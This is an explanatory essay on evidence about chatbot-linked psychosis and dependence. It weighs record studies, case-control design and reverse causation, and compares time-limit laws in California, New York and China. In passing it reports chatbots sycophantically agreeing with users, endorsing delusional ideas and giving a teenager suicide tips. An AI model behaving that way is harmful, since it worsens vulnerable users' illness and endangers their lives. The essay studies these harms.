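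The dates need similar caution. Among the 86 reports with a date, most harms began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the flattering version of ChatGPT appeared in April 2025, the same month ChatGPT gained memory across chats, but they add that growing use may explain the pattern. The timing of the form could also explain it, because the form opened in August 2025 and people are more likely to report recent harms than ones from two years earlier.

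### Searching psychiatric records

Medical records avoid some of these problems, because clinicians write them for other reasons and researchers know how many patients they cover. Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that the search covered more than ten million notes and used the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", plus 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Two researchers independently read the 181 matching notes, which concerned 126 patients, and discussed any disagreements. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Of these, eleven had worse delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had asked about self-injury, and five had used a chatbot to count calories, which worsened an eating disorder. Another 32 patients had used chatbots constructively,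 for example to understand their symptoms.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, but included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters sorted the 73 patients into three groups. In 28, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. In another 28, AI appeared in the delusions, but their notes didn't mention chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

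| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in the records | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Patients with any apparent harm | 38 (0.07%) | Not studied |
| Patients with worse delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| How researchers judged the link | Two readers, then discussion | Two raters, with a third to break ties |

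The last two percentages are similar, but neither measures the risk to patients who use chatbots, because the denominators include patients who never used one. Clinicians in Denmark don't routinely ask about chatbot use, so Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes probably did miss many cases. But some of the 38 might have become as ill without a chatbot, so 38 isn't a lower bound on the number of patients chatbots harmed.

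Østergaard's group says plainly that the study does not establish cause. But *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the partly AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. Anyone who counts entries in such a database will include errors like this one in the total.

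At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who used chatbots for ordinary purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Record-keeping could also explain part of the difference. Psychiatrists ask patients with a first episode in detail about the preceding weeks, whereas a patient of ten years has had many routine appointments at which to mention ordinary chatbot use.

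The raters also classified the chatbot's role using a typology from psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, been the object of the delusion in six, and been a catalyst of new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. Consistent with this, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication.

Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had occurred at a constant rate, 16 would have fallen in that period. Rapid growth in the number of users, and in clinicians' awareness, could account for the other eight. The researchers also write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second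 is a share of users in a single week, so they could differ even if both were correct.

Psychiatrists' impressions differ between hospitals. Torous expected a wave of patients at his Boston clinic but never saw one, according to Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the Vanderbilt team began its search because clinicians there had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. The records are consistent with both experiences. Twenty-eight patients in 40 months is about one every six weeks across a large medical centre, so many of its psychiatrists may not have met any of them. Because the search began after staff noticed cases, Vanderbilt may also have more of them than the average hospital.

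### How drug safety monitoring uses reports

Drug regulators have long worked with reports of this quality. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects, and analysts look for a *signal*, a pattern that deserves investigation but doesn't yet prove anything. One method compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs. The Human Line collection doesn't allow this comparison, because every report in it concerns a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their work "preliminary signal detection". An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) said its authors knew of no systematic monitoring of harms from chatbots.

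Assessors also examine individual cases, asking whether the reaction followed the drug, whether it went away when the patient stopped taking it, and whether anything else could explain it. These questions are hard to answer when the suspected cause is a chatbot. Østergaard's patient recovered after going into hospital, but he also received medication there, and most manic episodes end eventually.

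After a signal, investigators write a case definition so that everyone counts the same thing. At Vanderbilt, including patients whose delusions merely featured AI would have doubled the number of cases. The definition also has to leave out the suspected cause. If "AI psychosis" means psychosis associated with heavy chatbot use, every case is a heavy user by definition, and nobody can test whether heavy users are at greater risk. Investigators should define a first psychotic episode by its symptoms and then find out who used chatbots.

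They also need to know how many people were exposed, so that they can compare the observed number of cases with the number expected by coincidence. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT. If these users have the average risk of psychosis, about

900,000,000 × 27 / 100,000 = 243,000

of them will develop a psychotic disorder each year even if ChatGPT is harmless. Many will be young, because young adults are both the most likely to develop psychosis and among the heaviest users of AI. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice. One would therefore expect to find such use in roughly 22% of first episodes at that age by coincidence alone.

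A small number of reports can be convincing when the condition is very rare. Thalidomide caused limb defects so unusual that a few dozen affected babies were strong evidence against the drug. But delusions are common enough that 102 reports among hundreds of millions of users could easily be coincidence. The reports could also be a small fraction of a real increase in delusions, and we can't tell which from the reports alone.

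### A case-control study of first psychosis

A *case-control study* could supply the missing comparison. Researchers start with people who have the condition, find similar people who don't, and compare the two groups' past exposure. For a rare illness, this is much cheaper than a cohort study, which would have to follow more than a million people for a year to observe 300 new cases of psychotic disorder.

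As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers recruit 300 people aged 16 to 35 when they first seek treatment for psychosis, and 600 people of the same ages from the same districts who have never had psychosis. They then find out how often each person used chatbots during the same period.

| | Several times a day | Less often or never |
|---|---|---|
| First psychosis | 60 | 240 |
| No psychosis | 60 | 540 |

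The odds ratio is (60/240) / (60/540), or 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 3.3. Because psychosis is rare, this is close to the ratio of risks. If the overall rate is 27 per 100,000 a year and 10% of people are heavy users, the rates are about 54 for heavy users and 24 for everyone else. If heavy use caused the whole difference, about one heavy user in 3,300 would develop psychosis each year because of it.

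The comparison group has to come from the same population as the patients. People recruited through an online survey site might use chatbots more than most people, which would hide a real effect. Memory is another source of error. A family trying to understand a son's breakdown may recall every late night he spent with ChatGPT, while the parents of a healthy student have no reason to remember any.

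The most serious problem is reverse causation. Many psychotic illnesses begin with months or years of milder symptoms, such as odd beliefs or a feeling that ordinary events carry special meaning. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers", so they may turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming ill.

A survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 shows how large this bias could be (Buck and Maheux, 2026, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*). People with many distressing psychosis-like experiences were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. But among those who had tried it, 22.0% of this higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the rest (odds ratio 2.56). Participants answered only once,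 so the survey can't show whether the experiences or the frequent use came first, and a high score on its questionnaire doesn't mean that someone is about to develop psychosis.

Suppose that chatbots are harmless, that early symptoms caused this difference, and that future patients in a case-control study use AI as the higher-risk group did. The study would still find an odds ratio of about 2.56, which is larger than the 2.25 in the invented example. Adjusting for diagnoses wouldn't remove the bias, because few people at this stage have been diagnosed.

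The usual remedy is to ignore exposure shortly before the illness. Researchers could date the first symptoms from interviews with patients and relatives, and count only chatbot use from at least a year earlier. This works well for tobacco and lung cancer, because the disease takes decades to develop. But Østergaard's patient became manic within eight weeks, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks. If chatbots act that fast, a one-year gap would exclude the conversations that caused the illness, but without a gap, researchers couldn't tell whether chatbot use caused the illness or resulted from its early symptoms.

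Chat logs could help establish the order of events because they have exact dates. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan to compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Researchers could check whether a delusional idea first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's replies, and whether the user stopped sleeping before or after the conversations grew longer. They would also need logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Otherwise they could not tell whether flattering replies are more common before a psychotic episode or equally common among all heavy users.

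### Cause, new content or accelerator

There is a plausible mechanism by which chatbots could cause delusions. *Characterizing the spiral* hypothesizes that chatbots adopt a user's language, tailor replies to that user and agree too readily, and that together these habits may amplify a false belief. The tests with real chat histories described earlier show that models often endorse delusional ideas. Older media are an imperfect comparison, because a television can't reply to a viewer who thinks the newsreader is sending them messages.

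Sceptics answer that delusions have always featured the technology of the day. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients in earlier decades believed they were receiving messages through the radio, television or the internet. Radio is not thought to have caused their illness. On this view, someone who would once have heard secret messages in a broadcast now finds them in ChatGPT, and the number of people with psychosis stays the same.

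According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, vulnerable people may be drawn to intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. This intermediate possibility seems to fit the current evidence best. The Vanderbilt raters found 18 amplifiers and only three catalysts, which is consistent with it, though psychiatric notes are a poor record of the mild symptoms that would distinguish the two. The evidence that chatbots produce psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well still comes from only a handful of patients.

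A chatbot can do serious harm even if it only hastens an illness that would have occurred anyway. Someone who would have fallen ill at 30 may fall ill at 25 and lose a job and a marriage. A chatbot that contradicts a doctor may also delay treatment, whatever started the illness.

National health registers could help distinguish these possibilities, because they record new diagnoses whether or not a clinician asks about AI. If chatbots only supply new content for delusions, the themes of delusions will change but the number of first episodes will not. If chatbots cause psychosis, the number will rise and stay higher. If they only bring forward illnesses that would have occurred anyway, people will fall ill younger, and the number will rise for a while and then return to its earlier level.

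However, a register can reveal only a fairly large change. Denmark has about six million people, so one would expect around 1,600 new cases of psychotic disorder a year, and chance alone could move the total by about 80 in either direction. Researchers could detect a 10% rise, or 160 extra patients a year, but they would have to separate it from the effects of changes in cannabis use and diagnosis. A 2% rise, or 32 extra patients a year, would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

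## Laws that limit or interrupt long use

California, New York and China already regulate how long people talk to certain chatbots, as well as what the chatbots may write, even though researchers have not yet settled the effects of long use through cohort studies or health registers. Most of these rules require a reminder, which the user can ignore, but California will soon add a cap that ends the conversation.

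### The rules in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (Senate Bill 243, 2025) currently requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to remind them, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It doesn't require this reminder for adults. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required operators to send every user a notice and to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use. The final law doesn't require those steps.

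New York's rule covers users of all ages. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell people that they are not communicating with a human, both when a conversation begins and at least every three hours after that. *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* (Flack Broadcasting) lists this duty under "Interrupt extended use", but the notice to users doesn't have to suggest a break.

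China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots. According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) limits this duty to users who show signs of dependence, but the translation states it as a separate duty towards all users.

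| | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the reminder | Users known to be minors | All users | All users |
| Longest continuous use without one | 3 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Message | Take a break; this is not a human | This is not a human | Watch the time |
| Duty concerning dependence | None | None | Warn users who show signs of it |
| Data for regulators | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols, from July 2027 | None | Time of use and users' ages, among other things |

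New York requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, but these are different from dependence, which only China's measures address directly. A provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from an AI. The measures don't define dependence or specify how to measure it, so a provider that hardly looks for it will rarely have to act.

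California will limit users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours a day from 1 July 2027, under an act signed on 10 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Only a parent can change these default limits. The act also deletes the state's three-hour reminder but gives no date for the deletion. Under California's usual rule, the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, which would leave minors with neither the reminder nor the limits for six months.

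### Where the hours come from

The legal texts give no reasons for choosing one, two or three hours. A press release from the California Senate supports the caps by reporting that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion and that the average user spends 93 minutes a day with chatbots. These figures measure exposure, so they can't show that the second hour is worse than the first. They also may not describe most teenagers. In the device logs that Maheux and colleagues analysed, young users of generative AI averaged 2.37 minutes a day. The logs missed much reading and speech, but a fortyfold gap suggests that the two averages describe very different groups of users.

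To justify a particular number of hours, a legislator would need an exposure-response curve for time, an outcome worth preventing, and evidence about the people the law protects. The curve has the weakest support of the three. Kirk and colleagues measured a curve for how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship, but not for time, since everyone in their trial talked on the same schedule. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier users fared worse, but they had chosen how much to use the chatbot. The French trial randomly assigned people to be asked to talk to AI every day, but comparing them with people who weren't asked gives only two points, which is too few to show the shape of the curve.

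The trials also involved far less daily use than the legal limits allow. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about 28 minutes a day, and Kirk and colleagues asked participants for five to ten minutes on weekdays. A one-hour cap would have changed little for participants in either trial. The French results suggest that the limits could be too high to prevent some harm, because people became lonelier after being asked to have just one personal conversation a day.

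Researchers have measured some outcomes worth preventing, but these differ from the one that prompted California's new act. Trials have found small changes in loneliness and mood, whereas the act is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). A chatbot can give dangerous advice in the first five minutes, so a time limit protects against it only indirectly at best. The act also has separate rules on self-harm.

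California's limits apply only to minors, but the MIT and OpenAI trial and the trial by Kirk and colleagues enrolled adults. Teenagers might be more sensitive to long use, or they might have more free time, and results from adults can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Testing a reminder

The reminder laws count continuous use, so someone could talk to a chatbot for eight and a half hours a day, in three separate sessions of two hours and fifty minutes, without triggering a three-hour reminder. Someone who talks to it for an hour every evening would never trigger one either, although interaction harms are thought to develop through steady use over months. California's daily cap covers use split across sessions, but it applies separately to each company, so a teenager who reaches two hours on one service can move to another.

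The reminder provisions in the three laws cite no experiment showing that reminders reduce use or improve well-being, and they don't require operators to run one. The effect is hard to predict. A suggestion to take a break might end a session in which the user had lost track of time. Most users already know that the chatbot isn't human, and a reminder might hurt a lonely person who would rather not think about it.

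A company could fairly easily run an experiment on the timing of reminders. California's law requires a reminder "at least every three hours", so an operator could randomly assign young users to reminders every one, two or three hours without breaking it. The researchers should compare everyone assigned to each version, including people whose sessions never last an hour. They would have to count total use over several weeks, because a person who logs off at the reminder may come back twenty minutes later. They would also need a questionnaire about loneliness and contact with friends, because spending less time with a chatbot is only a benefit if the person does something better with the time.

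### Four steps from chemical regulation

Chemical regulators faced a similar shortage of evidence in the 1970s. American agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how the National Research Council responded in 1983 with a report known as the Red Book. The Red Book divides risk assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, relate dose to response, measure exposure, and combine the results to characterise the risk.

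Hazard identification for companion chatbots means determining whether they can cause dependence at all. The best evidence is that people randomly assigned to a relationship-seeking chatbot felt more distress at losing it than people assigned to a colder one. Forum posts by people who say they can't stop add some support. This is enough evidence to take the hazard seriously, though it doesn't establish addiction.

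The second step requires a curve relating daily use to harm, and the choice of curve can affect the estimate more than the data do. Suppose a study finds that using a companion chatbot for four hours a day makes 8 more people in every 100 dependent. One regulator assumes a straight line down to zero, so each daily hour adds 2 cases per 100. Another assumes that use is harmless up to two hours. The two regulators can then reach different estimates of how many of the same million users become dependent.

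| Daily use | Users | Extra cases, straight line | Extra cases, harmless up to two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 90,000 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 10,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 13,400 | 800 |

The first estimate is almost 17 times the second. The two regulators would also disagree about the value of a two-hour daily cap, even if everyone obeyed it. If risk rises in a straight line with use, the cap would halve the risk for the 10,000 heaviest users and prevent 400 of the 13,400 cases, or 3%. If harm begins only above a threshold, the cap would prevent all 800 cases. A cap is therefore a good policy if harm begins at high doses, but a weak one if most harm comes from the many moderate users.

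Radiation regulators have argued over this choice for decades. They have mostly assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, but in 2025 an American executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption. Changing this default could change regulation a great deal, yet according to the essay on forever chemicals, the order cited no supporting evidence.

The third step, assessing exposure, means finding out how many people use companion chatbots, for how long and for what. Surveys provide some of this information, though the one in Bradford didn't record how many minutes people spent using them. China's regulators should get better data, since providers' safety assessments must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Providers have to submit an assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered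 users or 100,000 monthly users.

### From one in 23 to a million users

The last step combines the other three into an estimate for a population. Kirk and colleagues found one additional person with signs of dependency for every 23 who received a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. If that held for ordinary users, a million people would include

1,000,000 / 23 ≈ 43,500

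additional cases. This is a large number from a modest effect, which is why small average effects can matter for products with hundreds of millions of users.

The figure is very uncertain. The approximate confidence interval for the difference in risk runs from about 2,000 to 84,000 per million, and it accounts only for chance. These are also not cases of a disorder, and about 210,000 people in a million would have shown the same signs with the colder chatbot.

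Ordinary users may also differ from the trial's participants. People who choose a companion chatbot may become attached to it more easily, or may benefit more from it. The estimate also applies to a million people who switch from a cold chatbot to a warm one, and most real products probably differ by less than that. If only a tenth of a company's users made that switch, the estimate would fall to about 4,350 per million users.

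Even a precise version of this number would not help set a time limit, because the trial didn't vary usage time. The number is more relevant to rules about how chatbots behave. SB 1119 also includes rules of this kind, such as a requirement to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

The Red Book also separates assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Scientists can estimate how many people a two-hour cap would protect, but whether that justifies restricting everyone else is a political judgement. California could reasonably choose two hours as a precaution, but presenting that choice as a scientific finding would be misleading.

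### Provisional limits

Hours are a crude measure of exposure because two hours of practising French and two hours with a simulated boyfriend count equally towards a limit if the same chatbot provides both. China's measures partly avoid this by excluding services for work and study that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. California's definition covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant could well fall within that definition, and a 16-year-old could then use up the daily limit on homework.

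Benefits differ between people too. The two-hour limit may not affect a teenager with many friends, but it may take away an isolated teenager's only conversation of the evening. SB 1119 lets parents adjust the limits, which helps if they know their child well. But the defaults can't change unless a parent has linked an account, so the limit will be least flexible for teenagers with uninvolved parents, and some of those teenagers may be the most isolated.

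Chatbots also change while researchers study them. Asbestos keeps the same properties throughout a twenty-year study, but a small update can change how safe a chatbot is, as the essay on forever chemicals concedes. A curve measured on one version may be out of date before anyone can base a law on it.

Waiting for a final curve would therefore mean waiting indefinitely. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader similarly complained that chemical risk assessment could become a permanent excuse for delay. It is better to set a provisional limit, monitor what happens after it takes effect, and revise it, much as drug regulators keep collecting reports on a medicine after they approve it.

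Researchers could study the effects of California's cap by surveying teenagers there and in states without a cap, before and after July 2027, and comparing the changes in loneliness and time with friends. They could also compare Californians just below and just above 18, since the cap ends at that age. People also leave school and start work at about that age, so the researchers would need to check whether the same difference appears in states without a cap. Comparing teenagers whose parents raise the limit with those whose parents don't would be much less informative, because the families differ in other ways.

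The data that companies must report will not be enough to evaluate harms that build up over many interactions. Under SB 243, operators will report how many crisis referrals they issued, but the law bars them from adding unlisted items, such as the number of users. Suppose referrals rise from 10,000 to 15,000 while the number of users doubles from one million to two million. The rate would fall from 10 to 7.5 per thousand users, but the published figures would show only a 50% rise in referrals. China's assessments include time of use, but its rules don't require providers to measure loneliness or contact with friends.

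SB 1119 comes closer, because it requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and independent auditors to describe any tests of whether the protections work. But the first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The act also sets the one-hour and two-hour limits without a date for reviewing them, so the legislature will have to pass another law if the evidence supports different limits.
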